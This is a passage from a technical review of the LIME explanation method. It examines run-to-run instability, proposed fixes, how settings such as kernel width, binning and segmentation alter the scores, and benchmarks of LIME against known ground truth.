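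In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained the outputs of three language-model text classifiers with between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbations and compared the results with explanations at the default of 5,000. Average similarity was 84% and 82% on two datasets and 71.5% on the longer IMDB film reviews. The researchers did not report a comparison between repeated runs at 5,000. But the limit score is practically the same at every sample size, so nearly all of the difference should be sampling noise, some of it from the 5,000-perturbation run. Two default runs would therefore differ almost as much as a run with 4,000 perturbations differs from one with 5,000.

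Computing time often limits how many perturbations LIME can run. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) used LIME to explain why an image network labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". Their hardware could run about 100 perturbations within a 20-second limit, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different patches of the photograph.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures from 0 to 100 to help users detect instability between runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's score overlap between runs. They applied both to a credit-scoring model with 20 features, running LIME ten times and selecting seven features per run. The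 indices were high with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty but showed instability with a worse choice.

A high value on either index can mislead. Selecting seven of 20 features at random would give a VSI of about 35. In the three-part example, a LIME limited to two features would get a VSI of about 75 at any large sample size, because it always includes part 1 and picks the second feature at random. The CSI has a more serious limitation. If the intervals are correct and equally wide, two of them fail to overlap only when the scores differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs. The CSI would therefore be around 99 with either 100 or 5,000 perturbations, since noisier runs also have wider intervals. A high CSI mainly shows that the coefficients vary about as much as the intervals predict, although Visani and colleagues take it to mean that the coefficients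 are reliable.

### What the repairs change

Some methods for reducing the variation between runs give a more precise estimate of the score LIME approaches as it draws more samples, while others replace that score with a different quantity. A researcher who wants to use LIME as a reference explanation needs to know which kind a method is, because the second kind can make the scores more repeatable but also changes what they mean.

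S-LIME keeps the target and adds perturbations until the selection of features is likely to repeat. LIME's Lasso step adds features one at a time, choosing whichever correlates most strongly with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. At each step, S-LIME takes the two leading candidates and tests whether the gap between their correlations, $\hat c_1-\hat c_2$, is large enough that a new run would probably put them in the same order:

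$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the gap and $Z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in the new run as well. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many perturbations would make the same gap significant and starts again with that many. For example, if the gap is 0.5 standard errors and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME needs $(1.645/0.5)^2\approx 11$ times as many perturbations.

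Tied features would keep this loop running forever, so Zhou and colleagues capped the number of perturbations. With a cap of 10,000, all 20 runs on the tumour case agreed on the top four features, but the fifth alternated between two features with similar effects. With a cap of 100,000, the sepsis explanations reached Jaccard values between 0.78 and 1.

Zhou and colleagues describe BayesLIME, a Bayesian method, as a set of tools for analysing uncertainty in the scores, and their own method as its non-Bayesian counterpart. An interval around a score shows whether a comparison with another explanation depends on a difference too small for the sample to resolve, though it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

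In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute much of the instability on images to the kernel weights. Their formula sets squared distance equal to the number of hidden patches, so with a kernel width of 0.25, hiding one patch lowers a perturbation's weight to about $10^{-7}$, and hiding half of 20 patches lowers it to about $10^{-70}$. Almost no perturbation then has any influence, and the ridge penalty pulls all the scores towards zero. On one image, the Jaccard index between two runs with 16,384 perturbations each was below 0.4.

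This diagnosis probably doesn't apply to the LIME package's defaults. The package uses cosine distance, which gives a weight of 0.50 to a picture with half its patches hidden. Tan and colleagues found that LIME became clearly more stable at small kernel widths when they removed the weights. That would be surprising if most weights had been near one half, so they seem to have used a different distance.

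Their fix, GLIME-Binomial, draws perturbations near the original more often, whereas LIME draws all combinations evenly and weights them afterwards. The limit score stays the same, because drawing a perturbation ten times as often has the same effect in the long run as giving it ten times the weight. Tan and colleagues prove how many perturbations are enough for each method. The number for LIME grows exponentially with the number of patches, though the proof doesn't show that LIME needs that many.

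In the GLIME paper's experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 perturbations at a kernel width of 0.25. But by the paper's formula, the method keeps each patch at that width with probability $1/(1+e^{-16})$, so it hides a given patch about once in nine million draws. For a picture with 40 patches, 400 perturbations would almost always be 400 copies of the untouched picture. A regression on identical copies returns the same scores every time, and those scores contain no information about any patch. This could explain the stability, unless the implementation departs from the formula.

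A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the features instead of hiding patches. It needs no reference value, but its scores describe how the model responds to small changes in the picture rather than to hidden patches.

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, removes LIME's random sampling. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real rows near the input, so repeated runs are identical. Its scores describe the model's behaviour on those rows, and Visani and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor where training data are sparse. Fixing LIME's random seed also makes runs identical, but it only hides the sampling error, because a different seed would still give different scores.

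BayLIME combines the sampled estimate with a prior, a set of scores that the user supplies in advance. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior score, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ perturbations, $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, $w$ is the kernel weight and $\alpha$ is the precision of the data. If the prior counts for as much as the perturbations, the noise halves, but the score also moves halfway to the prior. Runs agree more because part of every answer is fixed before LIME draws anything. With a fixed prior, its influence fades as $n$ grows.

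Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from explanations of similar inputs, from other explanation methods or from tests of the model. This may well improve the scores, but it undermines their use as an independent check. Wu and Mooney, for example, had already filtered their training data with Grad-CAM. If they had also used BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior, some of the agreement would have come from using Grad-CAM in both steps.

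The approach that needs the fewest samples is to choose the perturbations deliberately. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) use the statistical theory of experimental design to find the points that determine a regression's coefficients most precisely. For one numerical feature, these are two points equally far from the input, one on each side. Querying the same point again would yield nothing new, so they scatter the remaining samples closely around the two points. They tested the method on a smooth curve, explaining 11 inputs with 100 runs per input and only ten samples per run.

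Stadler and colleagues note that a feature can have a positive score in one LIME run and a negative score in the next, and their results can be used to work out how often this happened. With a single feature, the correlation between a straight line and the curve depends only on whether the line slopes the right way. At the input with the narrowest kernel, the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for the designed samples. If the designed samples always gave the right direction, LIME gave the wrong one in about 30 of 100 runs. The same calculation gives 13 and 10 for two other inputs. These error rates reflect the tiny sample sizes and narrow kernels, which left few samples with any real weight.

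The designed samples also had a lower weighted squared error at 10 of the 11 inputs. However, on a curved function they estimate roughly the slope between the two chosen points, whereas LIME averages over a neighbourhood. The two slopes are equal only if the function is close to linear in that neighbourhood, and the theory behind the design assumes that error from curvature is negligible.

### Different scores for nearly identical inputs

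Some researchers use "stability" for a different property. Burger and colleagues call an explanation stable if it changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measure stability by running LIME repeatedly on the same input. They call the other property "regularity" and measure it by comparing an input's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data.

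Variation between runs is always error because the model and the input stay the same, but variation between neighbouring inputs can be correct. Suppose a bank's model uses debt to assess applicants who earn less than 30,000 and credit history to assess everyone else. Applicants who earn 29,990 and 30,010 are nearly identical, but a faithful explanation should give them different reasons.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the opposite failure. They generated data with eight features from a decision tree whose six branches each had a different set of three relevant features, and trained a random forest on the data. In 100 runs per branch, LIME mostly selected the features that divide the branches from each other, and in three branches these largely drowned out the locally relevant ones. In one of those three, drawing perturbations ten times closer to the input brought out the local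 features. LIME's original answers would have scored well for consistency between neighbours precisely because they missed a real difference. (The relevant features are known for the data and not for the forest, which might have learned something else, but the recovery at closer range suggests that it had learned them.)

LIME can also give two similar inputs different scores when the model treats them alike, because by default it sorts numeric features in tabular data into bins. Two flowers with petal lengths of 1.60 and 1.61 cm can fall on opposite sides of a bin's edge, so LIME compares each with a different set of alternatives. To interpret a difference in scores between similar inputs, a researcher therefore needs to run LIME several times on each input to estimate the noise, and then query the model directly to see whether its behaviour changes.

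### Stable scores can be wrong

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained neural networks on eight tabular datasets and measured stability by the cosine similarity between the score lists of repeated runs, where 1 means the scores are proportional. LIME with its usual linear surrogate had a stability of 0.999 on both California housing prices and wine data, with R-squared values of 0.297 and 0.321 respectively. They write that near-perfect stability is "often a byproduct of the surrogate's inflexibility". A linear surrogate has only one coefficient per feature to estimate, so enough perturbations will determine the coefficients precisely even if a linear function fits the model poorly.

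Their alternative, NDT-LIME, uses a decision tree with gradual instead of abrupt splits as the surrogate. On the housing data, its stability was lower, at 0.973, but its R-squared was higher, at 0.960. They suggest that variation between runs can help, because it raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That seems doubtful, since a user who sees several different explanations still has to know which one is right. The higher R-squared is better evidence for their method, although a good local fit doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

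Cosine similarity can also be high when the smaller scores vary between runs, because large scores dominate it. In the three-part example with 100 perturbations per run, two runs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 but an average Kendall's tau of 2/3. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the scores are stable enough for comparing explanations by rank.

Visani and colleagues acknowledge that repeated LIME runs can agree and still return explanations that aren't close to the model. The "not bad" classifier is an extreme case. With $n$ perturbations, each word's score has a limit of 0 and a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. A run with 100 perturbations might give "not" a score of 0.1 or −0.1, while nearly every run with a million will put it within 0.002 of zero. More perturbations therefore make the runs agree more closely on a score near zero, even though deleting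 "not" would reverse the prediction.

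## How the scores depend on the settings

Drawing more perturbations brings each LIME score closer to its limit, but that limit depends on the settings. Two researchers who explain the same prediction with different kernel widths, or with different ways of dividing an image into regions, are estimating different quantities, so their scores will not converge to the same values however many perturbations they draw. Premise 3 therefore requires both enough perturbations and settings that define the quantity that matters for the explanation under test.

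The three-part model from earlier outputs 1 when part 1 is present together with part 2 or part 3. The table gives its limit scores under six settings, all without a ridge penalty. All perturbations have equal weight unless a kernel width is listed in the row.

| Settings | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image rule: keep each part with probability one half | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% |
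| Text rule: first draw how many parts to remove, from one to three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 67% |
| Image rule, kernel width 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 85% |
| Image rule, very narrow kernel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Image rule, parts 2 and 3 merged | 0.5 | 0.5 (merged) | (merged) | 50% |
| Image rule, replacement that looks like part 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

### Kernel width

Narrowing the kernel has the same effect on the limit scores as hiding fewer features. For the kernel that Tan and colleagues use in GLIME, weighted coin flips are equivalent to unweighted perturbations that keep each feature with probability

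$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A very wide kernel corresponds to $p=0.5$ and a width of 0.67 to $p=0.9$.

In the three-part model, part 1 makes a difference whenever at least one of the other two is present. Part 2 makes a difference only when part 1 is present and part 3 is missing. The limit scores are therefore

$$\beta_1=1-(1-p)^2,\qquad \beta_2=\beta_3=p(1-p)$$

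Wu and Mooney blanked out each object with probability 0.4, which would give scores of 0.84, 0.24 and 0.24 here. As the kernel narrows and $p$ approaches 1, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 1, 0 and 0.

The kernel width can even change the sign of a LIME score. Suppose an existing loan raises a credit model's output by 0.2 for applicants with a steady job and lowers it by 0.4 for everyone else. For an applicant who has both a job and a loan, LIME's limit score for the loan is $0.2p-0.4(1-p)$. This is −0.1 with a very wide kernel, where $p=0.5$, and 0.14 with a narrower kernel that gives $p=0.9$.

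In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) ran LIME 100 times on a regression model trained on wine measurements, with 1,000 perturbations per run, over a range of widths. The score of one of the four features they plotted changed sign as the width changed. They call this worrying because a feature with an unreliable sign may well be among the top few that a user sees. They advise using large widths and consider LIME's default for tables large enough.

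They also report that every score goes to zero as the kernel narrows. This can't be true of limit scores in general, because their formula for linear models doesn't contain the kernel width. The more likely cause is the ridge penalty, which they left on in their experiments and which pushes scores toward zero when the samples' weights are tiny.

A large width avoids the reversal because the score then always reflects how the feature behaves across very incomplete inputs. In the credit example, the score settles at −0.1, even though the applicant's loan counts in her favour. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that LIME's default width for tables "cannot be regarded as truly local". The arithmetic supports this objection. LIME picks one of four bins at random for each numerical column, so on average three quarters of the columns leave their original bin. At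 the default width, even a perturbation in which every column has changed gets a weight of 0.41. For a table with 13 columns, the kernel raises the effective share of unchanged columns only from 25% to 26%.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured the error of LIME's surrogate at six widths, on five datasets with three models each. The error usually grew with the width. For a neural network trained on wine data, it rose from 0.064 at a width of 0.1 to 0.811 at a width of 4. The exceptions included a simple probabilistic classifier for liver disease, where the surrogate's error peaked at 0.449 and fell to 0.023 at the largest width.

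The largest errors should be read with caution. The outputs are probabilities, so a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, and a linear surrogate should do at least as well when tested on the kind of points it was fitted to. Errors above 0.8 therefore suggest that the test points, which came from a ball around the input, differed from the points LIME had used. This mismatch may explain part of the rise.

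### Choosing the width by local fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, treat the kernel width as a trade-off between local fit and stability. A narrow kernel improves the local fit, because a straight line fits a smooth curve better over a short stretch. But it also makes the scores less stable, because a regression estimates a slope less precisely from points that lie close together. When they tested this on a polynomial with a single feature, R-squared fell and the Coefficients Stability Index rose as the width grew.

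In OptiLIME, the user sets a target R-squared and the algorithm searches for the largest kernel width that reaches it. Visani and colleagues also recommend dropping the ridge penalty, which helps with noisy data, because LIME's data are exact outputs of the model.

One test applied OptiLIME, with a target of 0.9, to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 health measurements. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. OptiLIME chose a somewhat wider kernel for the older person, so some of the difference could come from the kernel width rather than the model.

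The target is itself a setting, and nothing about the model determines which target is right. In the three-part model, a target of 0.8 leads to scores of about 0.86, 0.23 and 0.23. Raising the target to 0.9 changes them to about 0.98, 0.12 and 0.12, which roughly halves the scores of parts 2 and 3. OptiLIME finds settings at which a linear surrogate fits well, but the resulting scores may not measure the same thing as the explanation under test.

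### Reference values and sampling rules

The last row of the table shows how much the reference value can matter. If part 1 is a grey patch and LIME paints hidden patches grey, hiding part 1 changes nothing. The model then outputs 1 whenever part 2 or part 3 is visible, so part 1 scores 0 even though it is the only part that is necessary for the prediction.

Tan and colleagues compared six reference values for hidden patches in photographs: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the patch's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 perturbations, the average overlap of the top-ranked patch stayed below 0.7. Two explanations either share their top patch or don't, so the top patch differed in more than three in ten comparisons between colours. Some of this disagreement could come from the sampling noise they found at narrow kernel widths, since they don't separate the two effects.

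The sampling rule affects the scores even when nothing else changes. Under the text rule, a third of the perturbations of a three-part input keep two parts, a third keep one and a third keep none. Each part is therefore present in a third of the perturbations, so its variance is 2/9. The covariance of part 1 with the output is 4/27, and dividing this by the variance gives a score of 2/3. The same calculation gives 1/6 for each of the other parts.

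These match the Shapley values only by coincidence. For a model that outputs 1 if all three parts are present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are one third each, but the image rule gives one quarter each. The text rule gives 0 for every part, because it always removes at least one part and so the model outputs 0 on every perturbation.

Researchers often change these rules along with the width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes a version of LIME that creates 200 perturbations by adding random noise to the input and uses a kernel width of 0.1. The LIME package's default width for a table of ten columns is 2.4. At a width of 0.1, a perturbation at a distance of 0.5 from the input gets a weight below one in 100,000. Unless the noise was very small, few of the 200 perturbations can have had any influence on the scores.

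### How LIME divides the input

LIME scores whatever units the user defines. If the user merges parts 2 and 3 into one patch, the model has two features and needs both, so each scores 0.5 and part 1 no longer has the highest score. If the user merges parts 1 and 2 instead, the merged patch scores 1 and part 3 scores 0.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this on a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Earlier research had found that such networks often rely on identification codes printed on the page. They used LIME to explain 60 predictions with two kinds of features: boxes around pieces of text, and patches from SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 documents. With SLIC patches, the code ranked in the top five in only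 five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

The comparison favours text boxes because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box result. But the codes' high ranks are plausible, since other researchers had already found that classifiers lose substantial accuracy when the codes are covered. A researcher who used LIME with SLIC to check the statement "the network relied on the identification code", and required the code to be in the top five, would have rejected the statement for ten documents in which LIME with text boxes ranked the code first.

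Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, also found that the image parts LIME selects vary strongly with the patch-finding algorithm. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the regions that people had marked. But agreement with people measures plausibility, so this result doesn't show that quickshift is the least faithful. *AttributionLab* (2023) reports a controlled test of faithfulness. With quickshift, LIME failed at one of the test's two settings, but it passed at both with a neural network that outlines objects.

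*LIMEcraft* (2021) recommends consulting subject experts on how to divide the image into regions. Experts can choose regions that are meaningful to people, but the model may respond to smaller or larger ones.

For tables, the bins play the same role. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a linear model with coefficient $\lambda_j$, the limit score is

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\,\big(\mu_{\text{own}}-\bar\mu_{\text{other}}\big)$$

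where $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the average sampled value in the input's own bin and $\bar\mu_{\text{other}}$ is the mean of the averages in the other bins. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the score is $3.33\lambda_j$. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin and the score is 0, however large the coefficient is. In an experiment with ten such columns, Garreau and von Luxburg brought every score close to zero by changing from four bins to five.

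Inputs that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same limit scores. With four bins, the values 0.1 and 4.9 both get $3.33\lambda_j$, even though the model multiplies both by the same coefficient, so 4.9 contributes 49 times as much as 0.1.

Some changes in how data are represented matter much less. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict income from census records, then replaced each person's age with one of three, five or ten representative values before passing it to the forest. Across 120 people, the feature rankings barely changed, with median rank correlations above 0.979. Rerunning LIME with a new seed changed its rankings more than replacing the ages did. But Patel altered only one of 12 columns and switched off LIME's own binning, so the result doesn't show that LIME's bins are harmless.

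### Inputs unlike the training data

Whatever the settings, most perturbations look unlike anything the model saw in training. For photographs, Tan and colleagues found that the typical distance between a perturbation and the original was about 0.7 times the norm of the original's pixel vector. Setting half of a picture to zero would change it by about as much.

When LIME perturbs tabular data, it can produce impossible combinations of values. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that it samples each column separately, so correlations in the training data disappear. If age and years of employment always fall in the same quartile in the training data, they do so in only one in four perturbations. The other three describe people unlike anyone in the data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Patel adds that if each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, LIME can produce people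 with two occupations or none. Telling LIME that occupation is a single category prevents this, but LIME still samples it independently of education.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) objects that a model is not guaranteed to behave on such perturbations as it does on real data. The three-part model shows how this can affect the scores. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 whenever the input contains fewer than two parts, because such inputs are unfamiliar, and otherwise behaves as before. Its outputs on the complete input and on every copy with one part missing stay the same, but the limit scores under the image rule fall from 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, 0 and 0.

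Unnatural inputs can also be informative. If age and years of employment always go together, a model that uses only age and a model that uses only employment could give the same output for every real person. Only inputs that match no real person can distinguish the two models, and with those inputs LIME would correctly credit a different column in each. An auditor needs them to find out which column the model uses, but should leave them out when studying how predictions vary among real applicants.

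Developers can also deliberately build models that LIME misreports.

### Whether any choice is principled

A precise question can determine the settings. For the half-empty forms discussed earlier, $p$ should be 0.5, and if each field were missing only 10% of the time, it should be 0.9. The leave-one-out score directly tests a claim that the answer would have been different without one feature, so no kernel is needed. But a statement such as "the model relied mainly on part 1" doesn't specify how much of the rest should be missing, so it doesn't determine the kernel width.

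Using LIME's default settings protects against the bias of choosing settings after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that the defaults suit the claim being tested. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose that every explanation method have a standard record of its assumptions and of any differences between the theory and the code, and they supply one for LIME. With such a record, readers can at least see which version of LIME a study used.

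A researcher who calls an explanation unfaithful could also report the result over a range of settings. For example, an explanation that names only part 1 covers 60% of LIME's weights under the image rule and 100% with a very narrow kernel. With a pass mark of 80%, it would fail or pass depending on the kernel width, so the researcher would need to justify one width before calling it unfaithful. An explanation that names only parts 2 and 3 covers at most 50% in every row except the last, where the replacement colour failed to remove part 1. Trying a second colour would expose that failure, and the researcher could still correctly say that this explanation leaves out something important.

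The researcher has to fix the range of settings before looking at the scores and give a reason for each setting. Otherwise, a defender can add settings until the explanation passes under one of them, and a critic can remove the settings under which it passes.

Comparing scores across a range of settings can also correct a mistake that no single setting would reveal. The "not bad" classifier from earlier gives both words a limit score of $2p-1$. At $p=0.5$, both words score 0, so an explanation that cites "not" looks unfaithful, but at $p=0.9$, both score 0.8.

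## How LIME does when the right answer is known

The hand-worked examples show mistakes that LIME can make, but not how often it makes them on models trained on data. Researchers have measured this in cases where they know the right answer independently of LIME. Some get it from a transparent model, some plant a feature in the training data, and some compute it by removing parts of synthetic inputs. LIME's results range from nearly perfect to hardly related to the right answer, and much of that range comes from how researchers define the right answer in each test.

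### The features of a transparent model

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first such test in the original LIME paper. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews, and limited each model to at most ten words on any review. LIME then returned ten words for each of 400 test reviews per dataset. Recall, the share of the words used by the model that also appeared in LIME's list, averaged above 90% for both types of model on both datasets.

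This is far better than chance. In a review with 100 distinct words, ten random words would on average include 10% of those the model used. But recall doesn't count false alarms. If a tree used three words, LIME could list all three along with seven irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Recall also doesn't measure the order, sign or size of the scores, so high recall is little evidence that LIME's weights are right. And LIME used 15,000 perturbations per explanation, three times the package's default for text.

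The same test included a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain that removing a single word often had no effect on a tree's prediction. The same can happen with the complaint classifier that needs only one of two words. LIME, which averages over many incomplete texts, was better at listing the words a tree uses.

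In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) also checked the order of the features. They compared LIME's scores with the coefficients of logistic regressions trained on seven real tabular datasets and one synthetic one. In the table, "shared" is the proportion of a method's top features that are also among the regression's top features, and "same position" is the proportion that also have the same rank in both lists.

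| Dataset | Columns | LIME, shared | LIME, same position | LIME, rank correlation | KernelSHAP, shared | Random scores, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| German Credit | 60 | 0.971 | 0.837 | 0.995 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 15 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.475 | 0.168 |
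| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.920 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Adult Income | 13 | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.363 | 0.188 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 23 | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 | 0.195 | 0.149 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.973 | 0.544 | 0.155 |

LIME's near-perfect score of 0.999 on COMPAS probably means only that it nearly always found the two most important of seven columns. Agarwal and colleagues write that they averaged over all possible lengths of the top list, but the scores for random explanations suggest that they used only the top quarter of the columns. On COMPAS, random lists of one and two columns would on average share 1/7 and 2/7 of their entries with the right list. The mean of those two fractions is 0.214, close to the 0.209 reported for random explanations, whereas averaging over all seven lengths would give 0.57. The other datasets fit the same pattern.

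Conversely, the score of 0.433 on the synthetic data makes LIME look worse than it was. A single misplaced feature can shift all the others out of position. If LIME ranked 20 features perfectly except for moving the last one to the top, no feature would be in the right position and the score would be 0, even though 171 of the 190 pairs would still be in the right order. On the synthetic data, LIME put 95% of the pairs in the right order.

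Both agreement measures are symmetric, so the scores are the same whichever list is the reference. If a researcher had used LIME to check explanations of the synthetic-data regression, an explanation that listed the exact coefficients would have scored 0.82 for shared features and 0.43 for positions. On the home-equity data, a perfect explanation would have scored 0.91 and 0.68. A researcher who didn't know that these explanations were correct might conclude that they were partly unfaithful.

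The cause of LIME's errors here isn't obvious. Agarwal and colleagues switched off LIME's bins and had it add small random noise to each input, so that it estimated slopes. The slope of a logistic regression's output probability $p$ with respect to feature $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}=p(1-p)\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so slopes and coefficients give the same ranking. This is why plain gradients scored 1.000 almost everywhere, a result that follows from the definition of the test. Over such short distances, the regression's output is also nearly linear, so 1,000 perturbations should have left LIME with little sampling noise.

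Units may also explain some of LIME's errors. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that LIME converts each column to z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the mean, before it fits the surrogate. A LIME coefficient is therefore the slope multiplied by the column's standard deviation. Suppose two yes-or-no columns have the same regression coefficient, but one is "yes" for half of all people and the other for 1%. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so LIME scores the first column about five times as high. Unless OpenXAI converts the scores back, some of LIME's apparent errors come from this difference in units, and more perturbations would not remove them.

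The 2016 and 2022 scores should still hold for the same LIME settings, because logistic regression hasn't changed since then.

### Slopes and contributions

KernelSHAP did badly in the OpenXAI results, scoring below random explanations on one dataset. This is probably because a Shapley value measures how much a feature's actual value contributed to the prediction, while a coefficient measures how much changing the feature would alter the prediction. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its actual value and a reference value. If an applicant's income equals the reference value, income gets a Shapley value of 0 however large its coefficient is. KernelSHAP scored 0.311 on COMPAS, the same as another method in the benchmark that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

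Carmichael and Scheirer instead tested whether explainers recover contributions. They used additive models, whose output is a sum of separate effects:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each effect $f_j$ is a function of one feature or a small group of features $D_j$, and its value at the input is its true contribution. If an effect combines several features, the researchers add the explainer's scores for those features and compare the total with the effect's true contribution. This lets them test models with interactions, but errors in the scores within a group can cancel.

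The trained models were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks built from separate additive parts. Error was the cosine distance between the explainer's list of contributions and the true list. This distance is 0 when the two lists are proportional, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

| Data | Model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
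|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

The two methods rank in the opposite order from OpenXAI, even on COMPAS and the home-equity data, which both benchmarks used. The benchmarks tested different models, but they also defined the right answer differently, and on each one the method whose definition of importance matches the benchmark's scores higher.

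A surrogate can fit a model well and still assign the wrong contributions. For example, the model $x_1^2+x_2$ at the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=1.5$ has true contributions of 1 and 1.5. With a very narrow kernel, LIME's surrogate is $2x_1+x_2-1$, which fits the model almost perfectly around this input and gives the correct output of 2.5. Carmichael and Scheirer compute LIME's contributions by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives 2 and 1.5. This reverses the order of the two features and leaves out the intercept of −1, which offsets the extra 1. Both slopes are correct, but slope times value is not the contribution. A slope can even have the opposite sign from the contribution, as at $x_1=-1$, where the first feature still contributes +1 but its slope is −2.

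The comparison also gives KernelSHAP an advantage. The model above has the same outputs as one with the effects $x_1^2+5$ and $x_2-5$, so no method that uses only outputs can identify the real pair. KernelSHAP measures each contribution relative to its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before scoring, which requires access to the separate effects. For an additive model, this correction makes the exact Shapley values match the truth by construction. LIME gets no similar correction, so the table probably exaggerates the gap between the two methods.

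That doesn't excuse all of LIME's errors. One column of the Boston data is a transformed measure of the proportion of Black residents in each town. LIME roughly recovered this column's average contribution to the network's predicted house price, but not how the contribution varied between towns. Its error was about three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, while KernelSHAP's error was about an eighth of that range. An auditor would have learned little from LIME about how the network used this column.

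Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas, such as $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$, and discarded 16 as invalid. LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for KernelSHAP. LIME usually failed because it perturbed a feature to a value for which the formula has no real result, such as a negative number inside a logarithm. The researchers count this as a limitation of the explainer or its code. These failures also make LIME's other results hard to interpret. For example, LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew only because the larger formulas it could explain were simpler.

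They then asked whether explainers that reproduce the model's output more accurately also get the contributions right. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 over the seven combinations of data and model, so how well a good fit indicated correct contributions varied widely. The 2021 paper describes this as a correlation with cosine distance, which would mean that better fit went with larger errors. In the later workshop version, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), they say they used cosine similarity. Similarity is more plausible, because KernelSHAP's scores add up to the model's output by design and also had the smallest errors.

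### Features planted in the training data

Another way to know the answer is to train a model on data in which a chosen feature predicts the label. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the model. The explanations evidently showed the snow clearly enough for people to notice it, but the researchers didn't score the explanations.

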